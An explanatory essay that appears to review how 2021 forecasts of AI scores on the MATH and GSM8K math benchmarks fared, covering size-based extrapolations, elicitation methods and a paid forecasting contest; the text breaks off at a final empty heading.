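# How 2021 forecasts of AI progress on math word problems turned out

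## The two benchmarks and how models were tested on them in 2021

In late summer 2021 a group of professional forecasters predicted that the best AI system would score 12.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, by 30 June 2022. On that day the best score was 50.3%. Both numbers come from *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022). Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, organised the forecasting contest and helped create MATH.

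A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, used to compare systems. Two benchmarks of mathematical word problems appeared in 2021, MATH in March and GSM8K in October. Both were meant for language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment (a "token"). The papers introducing the benchmarks extrapolated the trend in model size and projected that high scores would require models far too large to be practical. These projections proved too pessimistic. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the best MATH score by 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%.

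Any such percentage depends on the testing procedure as well as the model, and testers in 2021 made several choices that others soon made differently.

### The problems

GSM8K is the easier benchmark. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, the company behind the language model GPT-3, introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Contractors wrote about 8,500 grade-school problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one problem, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, and the solver has to find Jeff's share. Brad gets a fifth of the money, or 20 dollars, so Jeff gets 80.

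The team kept 7,500 problems for training and 1,000 for testing. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team fixed or discarded any whose answers disagreed. In a final check of a smaller batch, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems, so a flawless solver would probably score about 98% at most. OpenAI also gave a test from the dataset to a small sample of 9-to-12-year-olds, who scored 60%, although Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem.

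MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and within each subject they are rated from 1 (easiest for people) to 5 (hardest). In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different groups of two marbles he can choose. Two yellow marbles make one group, and two marbles of different colours make six more, so the answer is 7.

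A program grades each MATH problem by checking whether the model's final answer exactly matches the single correct one, ignoring harmless differences in notation such as 0.5 for 1/2 or a missing unit. It doesn't grade the reasoning, so a good solution with a slip near the end that changes the answer gets no partial credit. Hendrycks and colleagues printed one model-written solution that earns full marks because it reaches the correct answer, 8, even though its argument is wrong.

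To see how people would do, the same team drew 20 problems at random from the test set and gave them to university students, who had one hour and had to calculate by hand. A computer science PhD student who does not like mathematics got 8 right (40%), a student with no strong feelings about the subject got 13, and two who like it got 14 and 15. A repeat participant in the USA Mathematical Olympiad and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad each got 18. The gold medalist's misses were all small arithmetic errors.

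Steinhardt's contest took its 90% figure for expert level from that last result. Both the 90% and the 40% at the other end are weak evidence, because each person did only 20 problems. A single answer moves a score by five percentage points, and someone who got 40% on this sample could plausibly have scored anywhere from about 20% to 60% on the full test. The six participants were also all university students, who don't represent the general public, and Steinhardt thought that most people would score below 50%. The time limit also lowered the best scores. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that an expert with enough time could in theory get everything right.

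### From a model to a score

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes those numbers step by step until the network predicts text well. The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues tested that model on MATH, along with a smaller GPT-3 with about 2.7 billion parameters and four versions of the older GPT-2, the largest of which has 1.5 billion.

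Next, the model needs some indication of the task, because otherwise it might continue the text about Jeff and Brad with another question about them. Testers in 2021 usually provided this in one of two ways. In fine-tuning, they trained the model further on thousands of solved problems of the same kind, which changed its parameters. In few-shot prompting, they put a handful of solved problems into the model's input, before the one about Jeff and Brad, without changing its parameters. Brown and colleagues, who popularized few-shot prompting, acknowledged that its results had so far been much worse than those of the best fine-tuned models.

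Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 but only prompted GPT-3, so they trained no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters on their problems. The GPT-3 prompt contained eight problems with their answers but, for lack of space, not their solutions. GPT-3 could reply with at most 20 tokens, which was enough for a short answer such as "80" but too few for most working.

Another choice, which turned out to be important, is whether the model shows its working. A model can answer the problem about Jeff and Brad with just "80". Or it can first write that Brad gets x and Jeff gets 4x, so 5x is 100 and x is 20, and then conclude that Jeff gets 80. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, called these intermediate steps a chain of thought. They got models to produce them by including the working in each example of a few-shot prompt.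 Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, used no examples and just added the sentence "Let's think step by step".

In 2021 experiments, writing out solution steps lowered accuracy on MATH but raised it on GSM8K. Hendrycks and colleagues asked models for only the final answer on MATH because their largest GPT-2 model's accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote out a full solution first. They suspected that one early mistake derailed the rest of the solution. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it had to answer immediately. The GSM8K experiment used a larger model and easier problems, which may fully explain the different results. Still, someone who had read only the MATH paper would have had little reason to expect much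 from written reasoning.

Models usually got one attempt at each problem. A language model gives each possible next token a probability at every step, and *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method as taking the most likely token each time, which produces one solution per problem. For GPT-2, Hendrycks and colleagues used a variant that follows several continuations at once but still returns a single answer. With only one solution, a single mistake can make the answer wrong. In an example printed by Cobbe and colleagues, their fine-tuned GPT-3 correctly reached 5x = 100 in the problem about Jeff and Brad, but then wrote that x is 25 and gave Jeff the whole 100 dollars. The team had supplied a calculator that fills in results when the model writes a calculation in a special notation, but it didn't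 help here because the model put only the number 25 in the notation, with no division to carry out.

Majority voting reduces the effect of such slips. The tester lets the model choose its tokens partly at random, collects many solutions and keeps the most common final answer. Suppose ten attempts at the problem end in 80 four times, in 100 three times, in 400 twice and in 25 once. The vote returns the correct answer, 80, although six of the ten attempts are wrong. Lewkowycz and colleagues explain that voting works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and typically very few to get it right. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for chains of thought under the name self-consistency.

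Cobbe and colleagues had already used multiple attempts in a different way. They had a fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to every training problem, labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. On a test problem, the first model again writes 100 solutions, and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest. With a verifier, the 175-billion-parameter system answered 80 to the problem about Jeff. A 6-billion-parameter system with its own verifier answered 400, so the method does not guarantee a correct answer.

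Scores can also depend on how answers are marked. Hendrycks and colleagues compared answers using a list of formatting rules, while Lewkowycz and colleagues later used a computer algebra library, which recognises 1/√3 and √3/3 as the same number.

### Elicitation and training

Some of these changes don't require retraining the model. Instead of giving only a number for Jeff's share, GPT-3 can write out its working, or it can answer forty times and the most common answer is chosen. In the narrow sense, elicitation means getting better answers from a trained model by prompting, sampling or selection.

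Many people who work on AI safety use "elicitation" more broadly. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers ways to improve a model's performance after training, from careful prompts to external tools. Guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also include fine-tuning. These groups worry about what a determined misuser could get out of a model, possibly by fine-tuning it. The narrow sense is more useful for judging forecasts of mathematical ability because it separates what an existing model could already do from what still required training.

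By that standard, extra training on mathematics is not elicitation, because it changes the model's parameters. Before fine-tuning their GPT-2 models on MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues trained them on more than 100,000 exercises from the teaching site Khan Academy and about 5 million problems that they generated with the software Mathematica. Lewkowycz and colleagues built Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, by training an existing model with 540 billion parameters further on web pages and scientific papers full of mathematics. They then prompted it with four worked examples and took a majority vote over 64 solutions. Its score therefore resulted from both training and elicitation.

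Verifiers are a borderline case of elicitation. The model that writes the solutions stays the same and the verifier only picks one of them, but the verifier must itself be trained on thousands of problems with known answers. Majority voting needs no such training or data, which is why Wang and colleagues present it as far simpler.

### The starting scores

The MATH scores below come from Hendrycks and colleagues. The fine-tuned model's GSM8K score is 33% in a table by Kojima and colleagues and 35% in one by Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues credit their figure to Cobbe and colleagues, while Kojima and colleagues credit theirs to Wei and colleagues, who took it from Cobbe and colleagues. "About a third" is precise enough here.

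| Benchmark | Model | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, March 2021 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Extra mathematical training, then fine-tuning; final answer only | 6.9% |
| MATH, March 2021 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Fine-tuning alone; final answer only | 5.5% |
| MATH, March 2021 | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Few-shot prompt without working; final answer only | 5.2% |
| GSM8K, October 2021 | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Fine-tuning; one written solution, with calculator | 33–35% |
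| GSM8K, October 2021 | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Fine-tuning; verifier picks from 100 written solutions, with calculator | 55% |

The best MATH score was 6.9%, and it was still the state of the art when the forecasters made their predictions in summer 2021. It came from a GPT-2 model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. GPT-3 scored lower, but the comparison is very weak evidence about the effect of model size because GPT-2 had trained on thousands of solved competition problems and millions of exercises, while GPT-3 had seen only eight example answers without worked solutions. Hendrycks and colleagues had not reported how GPT-3 would score on MATH if it were fine-tuned, or if it were prompted but allowed to write out its steps.

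## Extrapolating from model size: the 10^35 and 10^16 parameter estimates

The four GPT-2 models that Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned on MATH scored between 5.4% and 6.9%, and the larger models did slightly better. The team extended that trend and estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, a size they called impractical. That is nearly 6 × 10^23 times as many parameters as GPT-3, which has 1.75 × 10^11. The PhD student who disliked mathematics had scored 40%, and the team wrote that even this score would be impressive for a machine.

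Seven months later, Cobbe and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for GSM8K. Extrapolating "naively", as they put it, they estimated that a fine-tuned model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems. They also estimated how much more training data GPT-3 would need to reach 80% at its existing size. This was harder to extrapolate because accuracy did not seem to follow a simple trend as they added data, but they thought it would probably take at least 100 times more than the 7,500 problems in the training set, or at least 750,000.

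Other people extrapolated from GPT-3's results in a similar way. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* plots scores on many kinds of task against a logarithmic scale, and most of them look reasonably linear, though arithmetic is an exception.

### The formula

Both teams assumed a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of percentage points:

accuracy = a + b × log10(N)

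Here N is the number of parameters, and log10(N) is the power of ten that equals N, so it is 9 for a billion and 12 for a trillion. The slope b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase, and a sets the height of the line. Solving for N gives the size needed for a chosen accuracy:

N = 10^((accuracy − a) / b)

Because the exponent is divided by the slope, b, a small change in b can change the estimated model size enormously. If a model gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in parameters, gaining 30 points takes three such increases, or a model 1,000 times larger. If it gains only one point with each tenfold increase, gaining 30 points takes a model 10^30 times larger.

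The same pattern appears in newer results that plot accuracy against computing power instead of model size. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* discusses a chart in which a model's accuracy on a hard high-school competition rises in a straight line as computing power grows on a logarithmic scale. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore requires multiplying the computing power by the same factor, even though the straight line can look like steady progress.

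### Reconstructing the two numbers

Neither team published its a and b. The calculations below are reconstructions from the scores, and they come close to the published estimates.

On MATH, GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters, 6.2% with 0.3 billion, 6.4% with 0.7 billion and 6.9% with 1.5 billion. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by 1.5 points while size grew 15-fold, or about 1.18 tenfold increases. The slope is therefore 1.5 / 1.18, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the 33.1 points between 6.9% and 40% would take about 26 tenfold increases, and multiplying 1.5 billion by 10^26 gives 1.5 × 10^35 parameters. A least-squares line through all four points gives about 10^36, so the team could have used either method.

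Cobbe and colleagues plotted most of their GSM8K fine-tuning results without printing the numbers, but their text gives 20.6% for the model with 6 billion parameters. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) lists 34.0% for the 175-billion-parameter model. That is a gain of 13.4 points over a 29-fold increase in size, or about 9.1 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the remaining 46 points to reach 80% would take about five more tenfold increases, or 10^16.3 parameters. Using 33% or 35% for the larger model changes the result to 10^16.8 or 10^15.8, so the published 10^16 is about what this method should give.

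The GSM8K line is much better supported than the MATH line. Its data cover about one and a half tenfold increases in model size, and it extrapolates five further tenfold increases. The MATH data cover a little over one tenfold increase, and the line extrapolates 26 more.

### How fragile the MATH estimate is

Any two of the four GPT-2 scores define a line, and the six possible lines disagree wildly.

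| Pair of GPT-2 models (parameters) | Points per tenfold increase | Parameters needed for 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion and 0.3 billion | 1.7 | 10^29 |
| 0.7 billion and 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 10^31 |
| 0.1 billion and 1.5 billion | 1.3 | 10^35 |
| 0.1 billion and 0.7 billion | 1.2 | 10^37 |
| 0.3 billion and 1.5 billion | 1.0 | 10^42 |
| 0.3 billion and 0.7 billion | 0.5 | 10^71 |

The main estimate is sensitive even to rounding. The published sizes are given in billions to one decimal place, and if the smallest model had 0.12 billion parameters instead of 0.10 billion, the estimate would fall from 10^35 to about 10^33.

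Chance also affects the scores. The test set has 5,000 problems, and a model that gets around 6% of them right has a standard error of about 0.35 points, meaning that a different set of 5,000 similar problems would typically shift its score by about that much. The gap of 1.5 points between the smallest and largest models therefore has a standard error of nearly 0.5 points, if the errors are independent. They are probably somewhat correlated, since the models answered the same problems, but repeating the training would add more variation. Changing the gap by one standard error in either direction gives estimates between about 10^29 and 10^47 parameters. A 95% interval runs from roughly 10^25 to 10^79.

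So the exponent 35 has almost no precision. But noise doesn't explain why the estimate was so far from what happened. Even 10^25 parameters would have been impractical, and Minerva passed 40% in 2022 with 540 billion. A straight line from GPT-2's 6.9% to 40% at that size would need a slope of about 13 points per tenfold increase in parameters. That is ten times the measured slope, a larger difference than sampling error could plausibly produce. The mistake must have been assuming that the line would stay straight or that only size would change.

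### Why GPT-3 is not on the line

The MATH results already gave reason to doubt extrapolations from model size. Extending the trend line from the GPT-2 models to 175 billion parameters gives 9.5%, but GPT-3, which is that size, scored 5.2%, slightly less than the smallest GPT-2.

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 but only prompted GPT-3. That difference changes a in the formula, and perhaps b, so GPT-3 belongs on a different line. A smaller GPT-3, with about 2.7 billion parameters, scored 2.9% when prompted the same way. The slope between the two GPT-3 models is 1.3 points per tenfold increase in parameters, the same as for GPT-2, but the scores are so noisy that the match may well be luck.

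The conference version of the paper, from later in 2021, has a cleaner comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, which scored 3.0% with a few-shot prompt and 5.6% after fine-tuning. Model size was the same, so the whole difference of 2.6 points came from the method. On the GPT-2 line, the same gain would take a model about 100 times larger.

The fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model also makes the original extrapolation look worse. It had no extra training on exercises because OpenAI's interface did not allow it, so the fairest comparison is with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 that the team fine-tuned without the exercises, which scored 5.5%. The larger model apparently scored only a tenth of a point higher, well within the noise, despite having nearly nine times as many parameters. A line through these two scores reaches 40% at about 10^333 parameters.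 That number is not credible, but it comes from the same arithmetic as the 10^35 estimate, which the team kept in the conference version.

### What the lines held fixed

An extrapolation from size alone only applies if the model gets larger and everything else stays the same. For MATH, that meant the same extra exercises, the same fine-tuning and one attempt per problem, with the model giving its final answer immediately. For GSM8K, it meant 20 passes through the same 7,500 training problems, then one written solution per test problem, with a calculator.

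In the MATH team's own experiments, the extra exercises added 1.4 points to the largest GPT-2's score, which Hendrycks and colleagues equated to the benefit of about a 15-fold increase in parameters. In the conference version of the paper, a 0.1-billion-parameter GPT-2 trained on the exercises did about as well as the fine-tuned GPT-3, which was 130 times larger and had not been trained on them. Including worked solutions as well as answers in the fine-tuning data added another 0.6 points. But when the team added text from a mathematics question-and-answer site to the exercises, a 0.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 6.2% to 6.0%, a difference that could easily be chance.

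These gains were small in absolute terms, but the line is so flat that each point equals the gain from making the model six times as large. A reader in 2021 could reasonably have expected better training data to add only a point or two, but even that would have matched the effect of a large increase in size. Assuming that only size will change makes less sense when the line is flatter.

GSM8K offers a more direct check, because Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, on the same training problems and also took one answer per test problem. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 41.6% and the one with 70 billion scored 63.2%, about twice what the GPT-3 line gives at those sizes (21% and 30%). This tenfold increase in parameters added 21.6 points, compared with about 9 for the GPT-3 models. Repeating the naive extrapolation with the two Llama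 2 scores would put 80% at about 420 billion parameters instead of 10^16.

The newer models had trained on far more text, possibly including more that resembled the test problems. Yuan and colleagues regard the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as roughly the original LLaMA model of that size with longer training. The original scored 35.9%, already matching GPT-3 with a twenty-fifth of the parameters. The team concluded that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is a better guide to its mathematical ability than its number of parameters.

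Their results also bear on the estimate that GPT-3 would need 100 times more training data. The original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 16.5% after fine-tuning on an eighth of the GSM8K training set and 35.9% after fine-tuning on all of it, a gain of about 6.5 points per doubling of the data. At that rate, it would reach 80% with roughly 110 times the full training set, close to what Cobbe and colleagues guessed for a GPT-3 model with a similar starting score. Both figures are extrapolations, however, and Yuan and colleagues found that better models gained less from each doubling.

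But models can write some of the extra data. Yuan and colleagues had several fine-tuned models write new solutions to the existing training problems, and kept correct ones that used different calculations. Training on about 100,000 solutions, with no new problems, raised the same LLaMA model's score to 49.3%. This is still far below 80%, but an estimate that counted only problems written by people would not have included the gain.

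Probably the most important thing the MATH line held fixed was that models had to answer straight away. According to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the gains in capability since GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, have come from reasoning that models write out. ("No-CoT" means without a chain of thought.) *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which gathers 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers of prompts with and without written steps, finds that the steps help mainly on mathematical and symbolic reasoning.

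Still, the ban on written working is not enough to make the 10^35 estimate right. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 45% on a set of relatively easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately. Those were not the MATH problems, so the score isn't directly comparable with the 40% target. But no existing model has anywhere near 10^35 parameters, and better training had evidently made immediate answers much more accurate too.

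### Why the line cannot stay straight

Accuracy can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, but a straight line eventually does both. The reconstructed GSM8K line falls below 0% for models with fewer than about 34 million parameters and rises above 100% for models with more than about 10^18.5. Yuan and colleagues make the same objection to the straight lines in their own charts, and suggest that the logarithm of accuracy would in theory be better to plot.

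The lower limit matters more for the MATH estimate. If accuracy flattens out as it approaches zero, models that score 5% to 7% may be on the flat part of a curve that gets steeper later, and a line fitted there will badly understate later gains. Suppose a solver has to get all five steps of a problem right. If it gets each step right 55% of the time, it solves about 5% of such problems. At 69% per step it solves 16%, and at 83% it solves 39%, so the second 14-point improvement per step adds about twice as much accuracy as the first. Real models don't make independent errors at a constant rate, but the example shows how steady improvement on individual steps could look like very slow progress at first.

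Guessing may have made the low scores even less informative. Many competition problems have small whole numbers as answers, so a model that answers immediately can get some right without solving them. If much of the 5% to 7% came from lucky guesses, the slope partly measured how well larger models guess. The largest GPT-2 got about 15% of the easiest problems right and 4% of the hardest, so luck doesn't explain all of its score, unless easier problems were also easier to guess.

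A steepening curve would have been hard to detect from four scores within 1.5 points of one another. Later work on predicting benchmark scores, such as Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, uses S-shaped curves, which level off at both the low and high ends of the score range.

### Whether these were forecasts

Neither estimate came with a date or a probability. Steinhardt, a co-author of the MATH paper, did make dated forecasts in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. He and his research group spent an hour listing considerations and looking up information, made first guesses, discussed them and then revised them. The 10^35 figure, by contrast, comes from one sentence of arithmetic that assumes a log-linear trend.

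Both teams used their numbers to argue for new methods. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that progress on MATH with practical resources would need new algorithms from the wider research community. Cobbe and colleagues cited the MATH results as strong motivation to look for methods that improve faster with size. They then presented one, the verifier, and found that it helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in parameters. They also called high scores on GSM8K "a tractable goal", which suggests they didn't expect the field to wait for a model with 10^16 parameters.

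Read as predictions of what would happen if only model size changed, the estimates supported a correct conclusion. The models that passed the two thresholds differed from GPT-2 and GPT-3 in more than size. Minerva, for example, relied on extra mathematical training, written working and majority voting.

But that reading is a little too generous to the MATH paper. Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote that, if trends continued, using bigger versions of existing Transformers (the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3) would not solve MATH "in the foreseeable future", which is a claim about time, though a vague and conditional one. They expected larger models to solve LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, "soon" if trends continued, and in the conference version they added that a programming benchmark should be solved after a few more tenfold increases. Someone who read this in 2021 would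 have concluded that MATH would remain unsolved much longer than the other benchmarks, and the paper gave no reason to think otherwise.

Taken literally, the claim about the foreseeable future was probably not wrong. A proper test would need a vastly larger GPT-2 with the same training and the same one-shot answers, and later developers changed the training along with the size. However, Minerva was still a Transformer, and it scored 50.3% about fifteen months after the paper appeared. Its advances were also less radical than the "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs" that the MATH team had thought necessary. Minerva used extra mathematical training and written solutions, both of which the team had already tried on a small scale.

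Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that once models' own mistakes no longer led them into further errors, worked solutions could in principle teach them to use intermediate steps and score higher. They didn't estimate when that might happen or how many points it would add, and the 10^35 figure doesn't account for it.

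## What paid forecasters and researchers predicted, and how the predictions scored

The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest collectively predicted that the best MATH score would reach 52% by June 2025. On the GPT-2 trend line, reaching that score would take a model with about 10^45 parameters, so they evidently didn't treat the 10^35 estimate as a forecast. They must have expected something besides size to improve, or the line to bend upwards. Progress was still much faster than they predicted.

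### How the contest worked

Steinhardt's research group commissioned the contest through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The contest opened in August 2021 and closed at the end of September, shortly before Cobbe and colleagues published GSM8K and their results with verifiers.

Participants predicted the state of the art on four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level; Something Something v2, which tests whether a model can recognise what happens in a video; and a test of adversarial robustness that uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. In the robustness test, an attacker alters each picture slightly to fool the model, and the score is the share of pictures that the model still labels correctly. Two other questions were about computing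 power.

The pay was low. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for its four yearly questions, which Steinhardt calculated as about $80 per participant, or $20 per question. The first year paid less than that average because only $3,000 of the contest's $30,000 was for 2022. If that year's six questions shared it equally, the one about MATH paid $500 in total, or $7 to $8 per person.

Participants gave probability distributions instead of single numbers, and Hypermind typically pays according to a proper scoring rule, under which people get the best score on average by reporting what they really believe. One common example, the logarithmic rule, scores forecasters by the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the MATH record will pass 40%. If they report 10%, their expected score is 0.1 × ln(0.1) + 0.9 × ln(0.9),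 or −0.33. If they report 1% to look more certain, it falls to −0.47. Rules like this reward forecasters for being calibrated, meaning that events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

A fixed prize pool discourages forecasters from explaining their reasoning, because doing so helps their rivals. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, complained that the question pages contained very little discussion. The contest therefore left a good record of the predictions but little explanation of the reasoning behind them.

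The participants' level of expertise is also unclear. In a 2023 review of AI predictions, the blog Planned Obsolescence calls them superforecasters, a term for generalist forecasters with strong records. But as far as Lifland could tell, anyone could enter. Steinhardt later said that his forecasters didn't seem especially good at AI questions, or else weren't trying hard enough.

### Which scores counted

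The rules for MATH, which Steinhardt quotes in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, were permissive. A model could use "scratch space" to write out its working before giving its answer. Developers could train the model in any way that didn't use the test set. They didn't have to release the model, but they had to report its score in a paper or through an official channel such as a company blog. Steinhardt would settle unclear cases.

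These rules don't mention calculators, and people later disagreed about whether a model could use one. In the comments on Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), someone who had helped collect the human results for MATH wrote that using calculators or scripts disqualified a result. That person had already specified this in early 2022, in a comment on a Metaculus question, and argued that a program can solve many competition problems by trying a thousand candidate answers. Another commenter replied that the question's text didn't rule out calculators. Steinhardt seems to have assumed in July 2022 that calculators would be allowed, because he listed them among the ways the next year's score might rise.

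For June 2022 the dispute makes no difference, since Minerva didn't use a calculator. It matters more for the later dates.

### The MATH forecasts and results

| Date | Median forecast from 2021 | State of the art |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 30 June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| 30 June 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% |
| 30 June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

The 2023 result comes from *AI Forecasting Two Years In*. The same research team had a system that scored about 10 points higher, but it didn't count because they had trained it on data the rules excluded.

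The last two results are only lower bounds. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) covered the same dates under the same rules, but its answers were still unsettled in October 2025. A record can't fall, so the figure for June 2024 must be at least the previous year's 69.6%. If calculators count, it is at least 84.3%, which a version of GPT-4 that could run code had reached by August 2023. For 2025, Barnett's question resolved at 94.8% on 1 January, six months before the contest's last date.

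The forecasts were too low at all four dates. The group's median for 2025 was 52%, and Minerva came within two points of that three years early. Hypermind showed a range of about 40% to 60% for 2025, and the record had passed the top of that range by June 2023.

### The other three benchmarks

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
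| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (adversarial robustness) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Although the forecasters underestimated progress in some areas, they were close on video and slightly too optimistic about robustness. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because he regards robustness as a safety property, and it was improving more slowly than capabilities.

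Both large misses were on benchmarks for language models. The MMLU record was 49.8% when Lifland made his forecast. The group expected it to rise by about 7 points, but it rose by nearly 18, about 2.4 times as much. On MATH they expected a gain of about 6 points, and the actual gain was 43, about 7.5 times as much. Since the MATH gain was underestimated by a much larger factor, faster progress in language models generally can probably explain only part of that error.

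### Missing the median and missing the interval

A median is the value that a forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, so even an ideal forecaster will see results above it half the time. Whether 50.3% was too far above the median of 12.7% depends on how uncertain the forecasters said they were, which they expressed as a credible interval. A 90% credible interval leaves out 10% of the probability, usually 5% at each end, so about one result in ten should fall outside a well-calibrated forecaster's intervals.

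The forecast for MATH failed both tests, because the result was about four times the median and far above the top of the 90% interval. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered any score over 20% extremely unlikely.

The MMLU result was also outside its 90% interval. If the forecasters had been well calibrated and the four results independent, two or more misses would have happened about 5% of the time. The results were not really independent, since better language models raised both scores, so it may be fairer to count the two misses as one surprise. The video and robustness results fell inside their intervals, although Steinhardt noted that both were somewhat in the tails. All four results were towards the edges of the forecast distributions or beyond, so the distributions were probably too narrow in general.

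A forecaster could have kept the same low median for MATH and still passed the interval test. For example, they could have given a 90% chance to modest progress, with scores below 20%, and a 10% chance to a breakthrough, with scores equally likely to fall anywhere from 20% to 80%. The chance of a score above 50.3% would then be 10% × 29.7/60, or about 5%, which puts the actual result at the edge of the 90% interval. This forecaster would still not have predicted Minerva's result, but would have been much less wrong than the group.

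### How much the interface explains

Hypermind's interface made it difficult to enter a forecast that progress would probably be slow, with a small chance of a leap. On some questions it capped the standard deviation, a measure of how wide a distribution is. Lifland objected at the time that the caps were arbitrary, varied from question to question and made everyone's forecasts much narrower than they should have been. Forecasters also couldn't combine several distributions into one, as they can on Metaculus.

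For MATH, the cap on width was probably a smaller problem than the bell curve's symmetry, because the forecast needed a long tail only on the high side. If the group's distribution was a bell curve centred on 12.7% with a 5% chance of a score above 20%, its standard deviation was about 4.4 points. Including the actual score of 50.3% in the 90% interval would have required a standard deviation of about 23 points. But a bell curve that wide would put 40% of its probability below the existing record of 6.9%, which could not fall, so no sensible forecaster would have entered it even without a cap.

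A participant who commented on *AI Forecasting Two Years In* remembered that the interface also showed a plot of the current scores, and guessed that it had led less informed forecasters to predict lower scores. This is plausible, because a forecast of 12.7% could have felt bold when the screen showed 6.9%, about half as much. But nobody tested the idea, and a careful forecaster would have looked up the record anyway.

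Lifland's own forecast gives some idea of how much the interface mattered. He had a strong record, including first place on the overall leaderboard of INFER, another forecasting platform. He used the same interface as the group, but his forecast for the 2022 MATH question was narrower than the interface allowed. He also thought MATH looked extremely challenging and doubted that the record would rise as far by 2025 as the group predicted.

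After the result, Lifland called his forecast "quite poor". He said he would probably have given more weight to high scores if the interface had let him combine distributions, but he was 90% confident that the MATH result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. He thought there was a 40% chance that wider limits would have brought the MMLU result inside his interval. The interface is therefore a plausible partial explanation for the MMLU miss, but a weak one for the MATH miss.

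His *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) adds that he finished 70th of 146 in the contest's 2022 round. He did slightly better than average despite missing badly on two questions, so most other contestants presumably missed badly too.

Steinhardt also bought a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. He paid around $2,500, which was a high hourly rate. The group used Elicit, a tool that let them draw a distribution of any shape. They predicted the best MATH score in 2026 and gave roughly a one-in-four chance that it would be higher than 50.3%.

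Samotsvety's forecast is better evidence than the contest of what skilled people believed, because low pay and a bad interface can't explain it. Samotsvety were more pessimistic than the Hypermind group, whose median for 2025 was 52%. But their forecast does not give a probability for June 2022. Steinhardt inferred that 50.3% would have been much further into the tail for that date, which must be right, though nobody can say how far. A one-in-four event is not very surprising by itself, but it is surprising that this one happened about four years before the date they were asked about.

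The two checks are not fully independent either, since Lifland was a member of Samotsvety. He may have contributed to both.

### A result on the last day

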